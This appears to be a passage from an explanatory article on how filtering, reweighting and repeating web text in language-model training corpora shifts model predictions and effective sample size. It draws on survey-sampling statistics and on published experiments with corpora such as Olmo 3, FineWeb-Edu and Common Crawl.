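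The best weights also depend on the test. When Wettig and colleagues searched for the best mix of topics for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, science and technology rose to 26 percent of the text. For HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, their share fell to 2.3 percent. To combine topics and formats, the researchers multiplied the two sets of shares, treating topic and format as independent. In the raking example, this would give 30 science articles instead of 40, because multiplying ignores that science pages tend to be articles. They found that topic and format overlap little in their corpus, so the shortcut is reasonable there.

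In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a second comparison, which included the competing corpus of the same name that they built at the Chinese company Meituan. They sorted 50 million documents from each of several corpora into 26 topics. The three largest topics made up 48.2 percent of FineWeb-Edu and 26.5 percent of CuraWeb. They also reported the entropy of the topic shares, in bits. Raising 2 to that power gives the number of equally common topics that would be just as varied. That number is about 13 for FineWeb-Edu, 17 for Dolma 3 (the corpus behind Olmo 3), 20 for CuraWeb and 22 for Common Crawl itself.

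Li, Zhou and colleagues designed the categories and had an interest in this result. Their figures also show that the DCLM corpus is as varied as CuraWeb, so a strict quality filter need not concentrate a corpus on a few topics. CuraWeb itself gives extra weight to science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Documents about these subjects made up 20 percent of the text after the first rules and 34 percent of the final corpus, because the last stage samples documents by a score that combines the value of their content with their distinctiveness.

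The team traced part of the problem to ordinary cleaning rules. A standard set would have kept 32.6 percent of their documents, while a version with looser limits for technical text kept 87.3 percent. One standard rule deletes pages where too small a share of the characters are letters, which removes garbled pages but also pages full of equations. Reflection AI found the same fault in such rules. A filter's name and purpose don't show how it weights documents, so its effect on a corpus has to be measured.

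### Whether neural networks respond to weights

All of this assumes that a network trained under q learns something different from one trained under p. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) gave reason to doubt this. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, multiplying the loss on one class by factors as extreme as 256 to 1. Early in training, the networks favoured the class with the greater weight. After enough passes through the data, the effect faded, and for most weights the networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. The effect also faded in a language model trained to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases, but only after more than 100 passes, where 3 or 4 are usual.

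Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by becoming more confident. The loss on an example is roughly e^(−m), where m is the margin, meaning how far the network's output lies on the correct side. Multiplying that loss by 256 is the same as subtracting ln 256, or about 5.5, from the margin. That amount stays fixed while the margins grow without limit, so it matters less and less. Eventually, the examples closest to the boundary between the classes determine where it lies, whatever their weights.

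Deletion works differently because it removes examples instead of shrinking their losses, and some of those examples may have determined where the boundary lay. When Byrd and Lipton deleted part of one class, the networks assigned more images to the other class. Reducing the loss weight of that other class by the same factor did not restore the balance.

Later work narrowed the finding. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proved that when a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, weights affect how quickly it approaches its final boundary but not where that boundary lies. When the classes overlap, weights help determine the boundary too. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) showed that the effect of weights also depends on the loss. With a loss that shrinks more slowly than e^(−m) as the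 margin m grows, weights improved accuracy even in networks that fitted all their training data.

Language modelling is mostly a case of overlapping classes. If "The capital of Australia is" precedes "Canberra" 90 times and "Sydney" 10 times, no model can give both words a probability near 1. Doubling the weight of the "Sydney" sentences raises the best prediction for "Sydney" from 10 percent to 20/110, or about 18 percent, and further training does not undo this. But long passages are nearly always unique, so a large model that saw the same text many times could memorise each continuation and come closer to the cat-and-dog case. This risk is small because pretraining usually makes few passes through most of its data.

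Experiments confirm that the weights on training data affect a language model's performance. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics, then repeated the run on the same data with the relative loss weight of mathematics doubled for most of training. The score on a test of school mathematics problems rose from 27.7 to 38.6, and the MMLU score rose from 31.4 to 32.3. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, found that a formula could predict a model's performance from the proportions of its data mix.

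Two ways of implementing the same weight can produce different models. *Upsample or Upweight?* (2024) shows that repeating documents and multiplying their loss are equivalent if each update uses the entire dataset, but not if it uses a small random batch, as in practice. A batch with one mathematics document at triple weight gives a noisier update than a batch with three different mathematics documents at normal weight.

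The evidence is mixed on whether resampling or loss weighting works better. In the DoReMi experiments with billion-parameter models, the proxy model trained with loss weights predicted text worse than a model trained on data resampled in the proportions the proxy had produced, and worse even than a model trained on the original proportions. But Li, Zhang and colleagues found that loss weights reached combinations of knowledge and mathematics scores that changing the data proportions did not. The formula gives the target distribution, but how closely a model approaches it depends on whether the developer repeats documents or multiplies their losses.

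## When a filter changes what the model predicts

Language models learn the probability of each possible next token given the text before it (a conditional probability). A filter can make a word rarer in a corpus without changing these probabilities, and it biases a model's predictions only if it changes them.

### The conditional formula

Let p(t | c) be the probability, in the pool, that token t comes next after context c. Reweighting gives each document the new share q(x) = w(x) p(x) / Z. Adding up the new shares of all documents in which t follows c gives

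q(c, t) = p(c, t) × E[w | c, t] / Z,

where E[w | c, t] is the average weight of those documents. The same sum over all documents that contain c, whatever comes next, gives

q(c) = p(c) × E[w | c] / Z.

Dividing the first result by the second cancels Z:

q(t | c) = p(t | c) × E[w | c, t] / E[w | c].

Reweighting makes a token more probable after a context c if the documents in which it follows c have a higher average weight than documents containing c do overall. If all documents containing c have the same weight, the two averages are equal and the prediction stays the same.

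*Prediction of Finite Population Totals Based on the Sample Distribution* (Sverchkov and Pfeffermann, 2004) gives this formula for surveys, with a person's probability of selection in place of the weight. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) derives the same ratio for filtered training data, using an idealised model that predicts from the most similar examples in that data.

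Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fiction website has 1,000 stories about disputes between neighbours, and 200 of them end in violence. The context is one of these stories up to its turning point, and nothing in it hints at the ending.

| What the developer does | Violent endings | Peaceful endings | Probability of violence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps everything | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Deletes 90% of the site's stories at random | 20 | 80 | 20% |
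| Deletes 90% of the violent stories | 20 | 800 | 2.4% |
| Shows each peaceful story five times | 200 | 4,000 | 4.8% |

When the developer deletes violent stories, E[w | c, violent] is 0.1 and E[w | c] is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1, or 0.82. The new probability is therefore 0.2 × 0.1/0.82, or 2.4 percent. Both deletions remove 180 violent stories, so the amount of violent text a filter removes does not show whether it changed the prediction.

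The formula also implies that the filter's effect depends on the point in the story. Once the fight has started, every story with that context has a weight of 0.1, so the ratio is 1. A model trained on the filtered stories should rarely start a fight, but if a user has written the first blow, it should continue much as an unfiltered model would, though it has only 20 examples to learn from. The shift can appear well before any violence, because a filter that judges whole documents also removes the sentences leading up to the fight. If knives tend to precede fights, "knife" becomes less likely after "She picked up the".

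### Informative selection and covariate shift

Statisticians call selection informative if it depends on the outcome even among cases with the same values of the model's explanatory variables. *Parametric Distributions of Complex Survey Data Under Informative Probability Sampling* (Pfeffermann, Krieger and Rinott, 1998) examines how the distribution of outcomes in such a sample differs from the distribution in the population. For a language model, the outcome is the next token and the explanatory variables are everything in the context. Deleting stories about disputes is therefore informative if the filter selects the violent ones rather than choosing at random.

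Selection can be informative even if it doesn't use the outcome. Sverchkov and Pfeffermann give the example of Canada's 1999 Workplace and Employee Survey, which sampled workplaces at different rates according to their region, activity and size, with size taken from the previous year's tax records. When analysts modelled a workplace's 1999 payroll from its number of employees, the selection was informative because the size in the tax records was correlated with the payroll a year later. A filter that deletes pages full of slang could affect the dispute stories in the same way. If slangy stories end in violence more often, and the slang appears only near the end, the filter makes the model less likely to predict violence.

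Whether a filter is informative therefore depends on what the model conditions on. *Coherent and robust Bayesian inference under informative sampling via sample-level weight models* (2026) defines informative designs relative to the covariates in the analyst's model, so adding a variable can make a design uninformative. In the slang example, the filter would become uninformative if the context already contained the slang, or if a label at the top of each document recorded the filter's decision.

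In covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but the probability of each outcome given the input stays the same. Random deletion from one website is an example. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof that covariate shift does no harm to a model that can represent the true probabilities, and credits the original analysis to Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 paper. The true probabilities minimise the loss on every input, so a model that predicts them has the lowest possible loss under any mix of inputs.

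Mohri and colleagues suspect that language models handle covariate shift well but handle changes in the conditional probabilities badly. They expect a model to learn the wrong capital if it reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough. For a question with one right answer, they show that filtering improves the prediction exactly when the filter keeps a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. If 80 percent of pages give the right answer, and a filter keeps 60 percent of those but only 30 percent of the wrong ones, the right answer's share rises to 89 percent. A very strict filter can lower that share if it deletes nearly every page that gives the right answer.

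They also looked for false statements in Common Crawl, using a language model to judge pages that matched exam questions in four subjects, such as astronomy. On average, 2.0 to 5.9 pages supported the right answer, depending on the subject, and at most 0.23 refuted it. A filter for accuracy therefore has little to correct on such questions. The finding doesn't extend to questions about how disputes end, which have no right answer, so a developer can only compare the model with a chosen population.

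### The log-odds correction

With only two outcomes, the effect of a filter is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of violence divided by the probability of peace. Dividing the formula for violence by the formula for peace gives

new odds = old odds × E[w | c, violent] / E[w | c, peaceful].

Deleting 90 percent of the violent stories divides the odds of a violent ending by 10, from 200/800 to 20/800, so the log-odds fall by ln 10, or 2.30. Showing the peaceful stories five times lowers the log-odds by ln 5, or 1.61. If the weights depend only on the ending, the log-odds fall by the same amount in every context, but the change in probability depends on the initial probability.

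| Probability of violence in the pool | After deleting 90% of violent stories | After showing peaceful stories five times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 47.4% | 64.3% |
| 99% | 90.8% | 95.2% |

The predicted probability of violence falls most, in percentage points, where the context makes violence likely but not certain. A story with a 90 percent chance of ending in a fight becomes slightly more likely to end peacefully.

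Because the shift is constant, it can be reversed. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, explain how to do this in logistic regression, a method that models the log-odds as a constant plus a weighted sum of explanatory variables. Their example is war. Of 303,814 records, each covering one pair of countries in one year, only 1,042 involved a war. A researcher can collect every war and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, fit the usual model, and then correct the constant by subtracting

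ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))],

where τ is the share of events in the population and ȳ their share in the sample. The other coefficients need no correction. For the dispute stories, τ is 0.2 and ȳ is 20/820, so the expression equals ln 0.1, or −2.30. Subtracting it adds 2.30 to the log-odds and brings the probability back to 20 percent.

The alternative is to weight the observations while fitting the model, by τ/ȳ for events and (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ) for the rest. In the example, each violent story gets a weight of 8.2 and each peaceful one 0.82. King and Zeng prefer weighting in most cases where researchers know τ, because it works better when the model has the wrong form, although it is slightly less precise when the form is right.

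Both methods require the researcher to select at random within each outcome, or to take every case. King and Zeng describe a study that compares all the liver cancer patients in a local hospital with a random sample of people without the disease. The patients had also sought care and found the right specialist, so the study would mix causes of cancer with causes of going to hospital.

Content filters are likely to have the same problem. Suppose a filter detects violence mainly by the accompanying swearing, so it deletes 95 percent of violent stories about foul-mouthed neighbours but only 20 percent of those about polite ones. The log-odds of violence fall by ln 20, or 3.0, in the first group and by ln 1.25, or 0.2, in the second. Adding 2.30 everywhere would leave the model underestimating violence in the first group and greatly overestimating it in the second.

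### When the context hides the source

Deleting stories from one website at random is harmless only if the model can infer which site a story comes from, or if the sites don't differ. Suppose the 1,000 stories come from a crime site and a family site, with 500 from each. On the crime site, 180 stories end in violence, and on the family site, 20 do. The developer deletes 90 percent of the crime site's stories at random, leaving 50, of which 18 end in violence.

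If the context names the site, the probabilities remain 36 and 4 percent. If it doesn't indicate the site, the model's prediction falls from 20 to 6.9 percent, because 38 of the 550 stories it trains on have violent endings. The developer selected by site and not by ending, but the selection is informative because the site is correlated with the ending and missing from the context.

The deletion can change the prediction a lot even when the opening is a fairly good clue to the site. Suppose the opening's style indicates the right site 90 percent of the time, whatever the ending. Among stories that look like crime fiction, the share ending in violence then falls from 32.8 to 19.2 percent after the deletion, because more than half of the surviving stories in that style come from the family site. If the style is right 99 percent of the time, the share falls only from 35.7 to 33.1 percent.

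Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a small language model to identify which corpus a passage came from. It was right 98 percent of the time with six very different sources, including computer code, Wikipedia and scientific papers. With three web corpora that had gone through similar filters, it was right 75 percent of the time, where guessing would give 33 percent. Two researchers who tried to tell two of those corpora apart averaged 63 percent, against about 88 percent for the model. Models can therefore detect many clues that people miss, but not enough to make selection among similar web pages harmless. The classifier also saw whole passages, whereas a language model predicting the third word of a page sees only the first two.

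Mohri and colleagues tested the extreme case, the first token of a document. They started with 670 million tokens of Common Crawl and added twice as much text from other pages, shuffling the words within each page. A 330-million-parameter model trained on both predicted ordinary web text better than one trained without the shuffled pages. The advantage disappeared for the first token, where the model has no context to show whether the document is shuffled. Mohri and colleagues do not expect larger models to overcome this.

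### Capacity and data

The conditional formula describes the reweighted corpus, which a trained model matches only approximately. A model too small to distinguish the crime site from the family site will predict 6.9 percent for both, even if each story begins with the site's name. In the shuffled-word experiments, a 15-million-parameter model always did worse with the extra text, but the gap closed as models grew. Mohri and colleagues explain this with a simple linear model that has to learn several separate tasks. It learns them all, whatever their frequencies, if it has enough capacity. Otherwise it fails to learn some, and a task's frequency helps determine whether it is one of them. Covariate shift therefore does affect small models, because the weights influence which contexts they predict well.

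Too little data also causes errors, even if the model has enough capacity. King and Zeng show that logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events, and give a rough formula for the error in a simple case. By this formula, the estimated log-odds for the dispute stories are about 0.02 too low when 20 of 820 stories are violent. If the developer had deleted 99 percent of the violent stories, leaving 2 of 802, they would be about 0.25 too low. This error adds to the shift from the filter itself, which is much larger.

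Networks also do not copy frequencies exactly. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. A model that followed the frequencies would give each solution half the probability. When all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed one false rule, a model with 86 million parameters gave the right solution 48.8 percent, close to half. When the errors were random, it gave the right solution 59.0 percent of the combined probability of the right solution and every error that could have occurred.

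When the errors were random, the smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters, assigned the right solution a probability of only 18.6 percent. It spread much of the remaining probability over wrong solutions that were not in its training data. Something similar happened in a related test with no false rule in the corpus, where the smallest model assigned the right solution a probability of 64.1 percent and the largest assigned it 99.7 percent.

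Language models that had learned from ordinary text before being trained on contradictions behaved similarly. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) fine-tuned four models on conflicting answers to the same questions. GPT-2 XL gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and the other three models split theirs just as evenly. The conditional formula should therefore predict the direction of a shift reliably and its size roughly, at least when the text on each side follows a regular pattern.

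### Predicting German votes from biased samples

One experiment comes close to a direct test of informative selection in language models, although it used survey answers instead of web pages. In *Learning from Convenience Samples*, Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to predict how Germans had voted in the 2017 federal election. The prompt described a respondent's characteristics, including age, education, income, place of residence and political attitudes. The model chose among eight answers, including not voting.

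The researchers always tested the models on a random fifth of all respondents, and ran the experiment five times so that everyone was in the test group once. They drew the training data from the other four fifths and varied which respondents it included. The table shows the results for fine-tuned Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters, when the prompt included the party the respondent identified with.

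| Training sample | Share of all respondents | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 80% | About as accurate as conventional statistical classifiers |
| Students only | 6% | Vote shares considerably closer to the truth than those of conventional classifiers |
| Residents of Thuringia only | 5% | Too many votes for the conservative CDU/CSU, too few for the Greens |
| Unemployed people only | 2% | Too many non-voters, and slightly worse overall than GPT-4o without fine-tuning |

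Thuringia is an eastern state where the far-right AfD did much better than it did nationally. Both sets of errors reflect the training samples, which had too many CDU/CSU voters in Thuringia and too many non-voters among the unemployed.

Holtdirk and colleagues then removed party identification, by far the strongest predictor, from the prompts. Models trained on students had matched the national vote shares well when it was included, but now they predicted too many votes for left-leaning parties and too many non-voters, as in the student sample. We would expect this from the conditional formula. Students who identify with the CDU/CSU probably vote much like older people who do, so being a student makes less difference once the context contains a respondent's party.

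Reweighting the training data helped little. For the conventional classifiers, the researchers gave more weight to respondents whose characteristics were more common in the electorate than in the biased sample. They measured the error in the overall result as the share of votes that would have to change to make the prediction correct. When the training sample contained only students, reweighting reduced this error from 29.5 to 28.2 percent for logistic regression, a difference within the margin of error, and increased it from 34.9 to 40.7 percent for CatBoost, a method based on decision trees. Holtdirk and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is probably not the main problem. Students may vote differently from other people with the same recorded characteristics because of their friends or social milieu, and weights based on those characteristics cannot correct for that. Another possible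 reason reweighting helped little is that a sample of students contains hardly anyone who resembles a pensioner, so there are too few suitable respondents to give more weight.

The experiment covers one election, whose results were widely available online before the models were trained. The pretraining data also included a lot about German politics, which probably explains why the models could generalise from students. A model pretrained on a filtered corpus has not been trained on a broader one, so the results may understate how far a filter can shift its predictions.

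### Why developers can rarely correct the shift

Sverchkov and Pfeffermann also give the formula in reverse, which recovers the population's probabilities from the sample's. In the notation used here, it is

p(t | c) = q(t | c) × E[1/w | c, t] / E[1/w | c],

with both averages taken over the mix instead of the pool. In the example, the surviving violent stories have 1/w = 10 and the average over all 820 stories is 1.22, so 2.4 percent becomes 20 percent again. This requires knowing, for every document in the mix, how likely the filter was to keep it. The filter for GPT-3 deleted pages partly at random, with a known probability for each score, so a developer who saved the scores could in principle use this method. Most filters apply a fixed threshold instead. Every surviving document then has a weight of 1, and nothing in the mix shows what the filter deleted.

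A developer who still has the deleted documents could label a random sample of them and a sample of the kept ones, then compare the removal rates for violent and peaceful endings. This is practical for a few important questions but not for a model's predictions in general, because each context has tens of thousands of possible next tokens and needs its own set of removal rates.

Published records seldom give the rate at which a filter deleted documents with a particular continuation. The Olmo 3 team reports how many documents remained after each step, but not how the deleted ones continued a given sentence. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) studied C4, a widely used web corpus, and measured which mentions of identity made its blocklist of "bad words" more likely to delete a page. Pages containing "gay" or "lesbian" were among the most likely to be deleted. But this doesn't show how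 the filter changed the words that follow "My neighbour is gay and". That depends on whether it deleted friendly continuations at a different rate from hostile ones.

Small trials of different data mixes do not fill the gap, because they measure performance, and a model can score well and still give biased probabilities. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes corpus curation as a source of selection bias, but it also proposes predicting performance from the weights on a corpus.

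Outsiders can roughly estimate a model's training mix from its output. Mansour and Heckel had two models generate text from a single random token and used a classifier to assign each passage to a source. The resulting proportions were close to those of the training mix for most sources. But a correction also requires the proportions in the pool or in whatever population the user cares about.

Sometimes that information exists. If crime statistics show how often disputes between neighbours turn violent, a user could compare that rate with the model's average prediction for similar disputes and adjust the log-odds, without knowing anything about the filter. The adjustment would be right on average, but wrong for particular disputes if the filter removed stories about some kinds of violence more often than others. And if the developer had deleted every violent story, no factor could raise the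 odds from zero.

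## What unequal weights and repetition cost in precision

The bus company's weights removed the bias from its survey, but they also made the estimate less precise. Without weights, one respondent's answer can move the estimate by 25 percentage points. With weights, a villager's answer can move it by 40 points, because each villager counts as four of the ten people in the parish. Weights in training mixes can be more extreme, since a developer may delete one page and show another seven times. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for how much precision is lost to unequal weights. It is easy to apply to a corpus, but the loss may not be the same for a neural network.

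### Kish's design effect

Suppose n people answer a survey independently, and their answers all have variance σ². The variance of the plain average is σ²/n. If the answers have weights w, the variance of the weighted average is σ² × Σw²/(Σw)². Dividing this by σ²/n gives the design effect that the statistician Leslie Kish proposed in 1965:

D = n × Σw² / (Σw)².

D is 1 when all the weights are equal, and it rises as they become more unequal. The effective sample size is n/D, the number of equally weighted random answers that would give the same precision.

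In the parish survey the weights are 4, 4, 1 and 1, so D is 4 × 34/100, or 1.36. The formula assumes a population much larger than the sample, but the parish has a population of ten and a sample of four. Kalton, Brick and Lê give a better example with the same proportions in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*. A country has 80 percent of its people in one region and 20 percent in another, and a survey covers 1,000 people in each. D is again 1.36, so the 2,000 interviews are as precise as 1,471 from a simple random sample.

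Opinion polls lose about as much precision. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.9 points for a survey of 3,592 US adults, compared with 1.6 for a simple random sample of that size. If weighting accounts for the whole difference, D is about 1.35, and the survey is as precise as a random sample of about 2,700 people.

The formula fails when the weights are related to the answers. In another of Kalton and colleagues' examples, 5 percent of people in the large region and 50 percent in the small one have some characteristic. The sample with 1,000 people from each region then has a third less variance than a simple random sample, a reduction that Kish's D can't show because it is never below 1. Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, found something similar for weights that correct for nonresponse.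 Weighting tends to reduce variance if the characteristics behind the weights predict the answers. Otherwise, it increases variance without reducing bias.

*A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* points out that Kish derived the formula for weights that vary for reasons other than statistical efficiency. Developers, however, repeat a page because they expect the model to learn more from it. For a corpus, D therefore measures how much precision unequal weights would lose if the developer's judgement of quality were worthless.

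### The design effect of the Olmo 3 mix

Ettinger and colleagues publish the token counts needed to calculate a design effect for Olmo 3, but do not calculate it themselves. A source's average weight is its tokens in the mix divided by its tokens in the pool.

| Source | Pool (billion tokens) | Mix (billion tokens) | Average weight w | Pool × w² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 0.55 | 2,499 |
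| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 0.83 | 667 |
| Code | 137 | 409 | 2.99 | 1,221 |
| Mathematics pages | 34 | 152 | 4.46 | 678 |
| Papers in LaTeX | 21 | 51 | 2.37 | 121 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 4 | 3 | 0.68 | 2 |
| Total, before rounding | 9,308 | 5,929 | 0.64 | 5,186 |

If every token in a source has that source's average weight,

D = 9,308 × 5,186 / 5,929² = 1.37,

and the pool's 9.3 trillion tokens count as about 6.8 trillion. Code and mathematics pages make up under 2 percent of the pool but contribute more than a third of the last column's total.

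However, an effective size of 6.8 trillion is impossible, because the mix contains only 5.9 trillion tokens. Each token appears in training a whole number of times, w, so w² is never smaller than w, and the effective size cannot exceed the number of tokens in the mix. The error comes from giving every web page the average weight of 0.55, when the team deleted most of the pages and repeated some of the rest.

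About 3.15 of the 9.67 billion web documents reached the mix, so roughly two thirds had a weight of zero. If the deleted and surviving pages have the same average length, and all the survivors have the same weight, that weight is 3 × 0.55, or 1.66. The web's entry in the last column triples to 7,496, the total rises to 10,184, and

D = 9,308 × 10,184 / 5,929² = 2.7.

The effective size is then about 3.5 trillion tokens, though this is still a rough figure. The surviving documents' weights varied, with a maximum of about 7, which raises D. The document counts may also include repeats, since they list 526 million code documents in the mix but only 167 million in the pool. If so, more than two thirds of web documents had zero weight, but the surviving ones must have been longer than average, which partly offsets the error.

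Both calculations also treat tokens as independent observations, which they are not. Kalton and colleagues give a second formula for clustered samples, such as people grouped by village: D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of people interviewed in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between people in the same cluster. The average document in the Olmo 3 pool has about 930 tokens. If ρ were only 0.03, a typical value for household surveys, clustering alone would give a design effect of 29. It would reduce the effective size of the unfiltered pool and the mix by about the same factor, so it hardly affects the comparison between them.

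Even after both reductions, the mix would be equivalent to more than 100 billion independent observations. The random error in any common pattern would be tiny, so lost precision can only matter for rare text. Selection bias would remain however large the mix was, as Meng's identity shows.

### Trimmed weights and capped repetition

Survey statisticians often accept some bias to regain precision by trimming the largest weights, so that no respondent stands for too many other people. Pew Research Center (2026) trimmed weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles for this reason in another of its 2026 surveys. NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, explains that the reduction in variance should more than make up for the added bias.

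That depends on the sample size. Suppose a large district has the same proportions as the parish, and half the villagers but none of the farmers ride the bus. Trimming the villagers' weight from 4 to 2 lowers the average estimate from 40 to 33.3 percent, a bias of 6.7 points.

| Interviews | Total error without trimming | Total error with trimming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 villagers and 2 farmers | 28.3 points | 24.5 points |
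| 1,000 villagers and 1,000 farmers | 1.3 points | 6.7 points |

Total error is the square root of the sum of variance and squared bias. Trimming removes more random error than it adds in bias when there are four interviews, but with 2,000 there is little random error left to remove.

The choice of cutoff also matters. *Approaches to Improving Survey-Weighted Estimates* (Chen, Elliott and colleagues, 2017) describes how statistical agencies often cut an influential respondent's weight to 1 and spread the remainder over everyone else. This tends to cause large biases, and a weight between 1 and the original usually works better. Some statisticians cap weights at a fixed multiple of the average, while others estimate which cutoff would minimise the total error.

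Developers have a similar rule for repetition. The Olmo 3 team sorted the web pages on each topic into 20 bands by quality score and capped each band's average weight at 7, a limit they found by experiment. Such a cap also limits the design effect, because if no weight exceeds 7, Σw² is at most 7 × Σw, and D is at most 7 divided by the average weight. Olmo 3's web pages have an average weight of 0.55, so their D is at most about 13.

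The two rules exist for different reasons. Capping a developer's weights introduces no bias in the survey sense, because those weights express a preference. Developers cap them because a model learns less from each further repetition. The drawback is that a small source may fall short of the share that looked best in the developer's own experiments. The Olmo 3 team accepted this drawback in their search for the best mix, and ruled out mixes that would have repeated any source or topic more than about four to seven times.

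### Upsampling the best pages

Olmo 3 gave the worst 40 percent of pages on each topic a weight of zero, then fitted a curve so that the weight of the remaining pages rose with their quality score, ever more steeply towards the best. A flat filter would give all the remaining pages the same weight.

Under Kish's formula, repeating the best data gives a smaller effective size than a flat filter that selects the same number of tokens. Ettinger and colleagues give the example of choosing 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion. A flat filter takes the best quarter once, so D is 4 and the effective size is 250 billion tokens. Taking the best 5 percent three times and the next 10 percent once also gives 250 billion tokens, but D is 8.8 and the effective size is only 114 billion.

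Upsampling nevertheless produced better models in experiments that trained billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, matching the repetition that a full-sized run would need. The scores are in bits per byte, which measure how poorly a model predicts the correct answers to test questions, so lower is better. For a flat filter that keeps a share s of the pool, D is 1/s.

| Web pages used | Times shown | D | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
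| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best 50% | 1.1 | 2 | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
| Best 30% | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Best 10% | 5.6 | 10 | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| Best 5% | 11.1 | 20 | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| Upsampling curve | 0 to 7 | at least 1.7 | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

Among the flat filters, D rises tenfold with no consistent effect on the scores. The strictest filter has the worst result of the four for question answering and the best for mathematics, even though the model saw each page 11 times. The upsampling curve beats all four on every test, and in mathematics and code its lead is more than twice the spread among the filters. In further small runs, combining the curve with the team's chosen mix of topics worked better than either alone.

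D is therefore a bad guide to which selection trains the best model. The formula assumes that all observations are equally informative, but a model can learn more from some pages than from others. A model can also learn something from a page it has already been trained on.

### How much a model learns from repeated text

Counting the same survey answer twice gives a statistician no new information, but a network can learn more from a document by training on it again. Each batch of text changes the network's parameters only slightly, and after one pass the network has yet to learn most of what it could from the document.

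*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training for about four passes over the same text works almost as well as training on new text, and that returns diminish after that. If a developer trains a model on a trillion tokens four times, the effective sample size in Kish's sense is still a trillion, but the model learns almost as much as it would from four trillion different tokens.

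*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether to filter strictly and repeat the remaining documents more, or to filter loosely and repeat less. According to the summary by Mohri and colleagues, the study found that repeating high-quality text can work better when computing power is limited, but did not test cases where computing power is plentiful.

### Training on the unfiltered web

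Mohri and colleagues tested that case. They wanted to know how well a model can do with a given body of text when there is no limit on model size or the number of passes. Repeated training on all of Common Crawl was far beyond their budget, so they drew random samples from a version with 240 trillion tokens. They applied five filters to the smallest sample, which had about 670 million tokens.

| Filter | Pages it keeps | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
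| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop words | Those with at least two very common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Those without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Those that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Those that pass these three filters and others like them | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that are not duplicates and that a classifier rates highly | 2.1% | 14 million |

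They trained models of different sizes on each version, for up to about 100 billion tokens, and measured how well the models predicted other text. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little computing power but the best with enough. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on it than on any filtered version, and larger models reached that point sooner. A 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely ever to do better on the unfiltered sample than on the versions made with the first four filters in the table.

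The test text came from two filtered web corpora, C4 and FineWeb-Edu, and from Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic educational texts. The unfiltered sample therefore produced models that were better at predicting even filtered text. Results on three multiple-choice tests were noisier but showed roughly the same trend.

Only 14 million tokens survived the DCLM-Baseline filter, which is very few for a large model and might have made the comparison unfair. The researchers repeated it with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, and the unfiltered sample still did better. The amount of text kept did not fully determine the results. The repetition filter kept more text than three of the others, yet at least two other versions did better at every level of computing power.

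Adding junk did surprisingly little harm. The team made up 10,000 nonsense words from random letters and mixed documents of these words into the sample. Small models got worse, but the harm shrank as the models grew, and a modest amount of nonsense helped slightly. As with the earlier result on shuffled words, they suggest that a large model can learn to recognise junk and handle it separately.

### The projected crossover

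To test whether the unfiltered web would win at full scale, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters, using only the RefinedWeb filter. The training needed for unfiltered data to win grew faster than the sample. A billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered data needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample to beat one trained on the filtered version, three passes over a 2-billion-token sample and ten over the 10-billion-token one. For models with 80 million parameters, unfiltered data won at the smallest sample size but never at the largest.

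They fitted two trends to these results, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter, as in DeepSeek V4, and the other assuming four passes over the data. From both, they predicted that training on all 240 trillion tokens would beat training on their RefinedWeb subset at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ they give for the largest training runs, though they also cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

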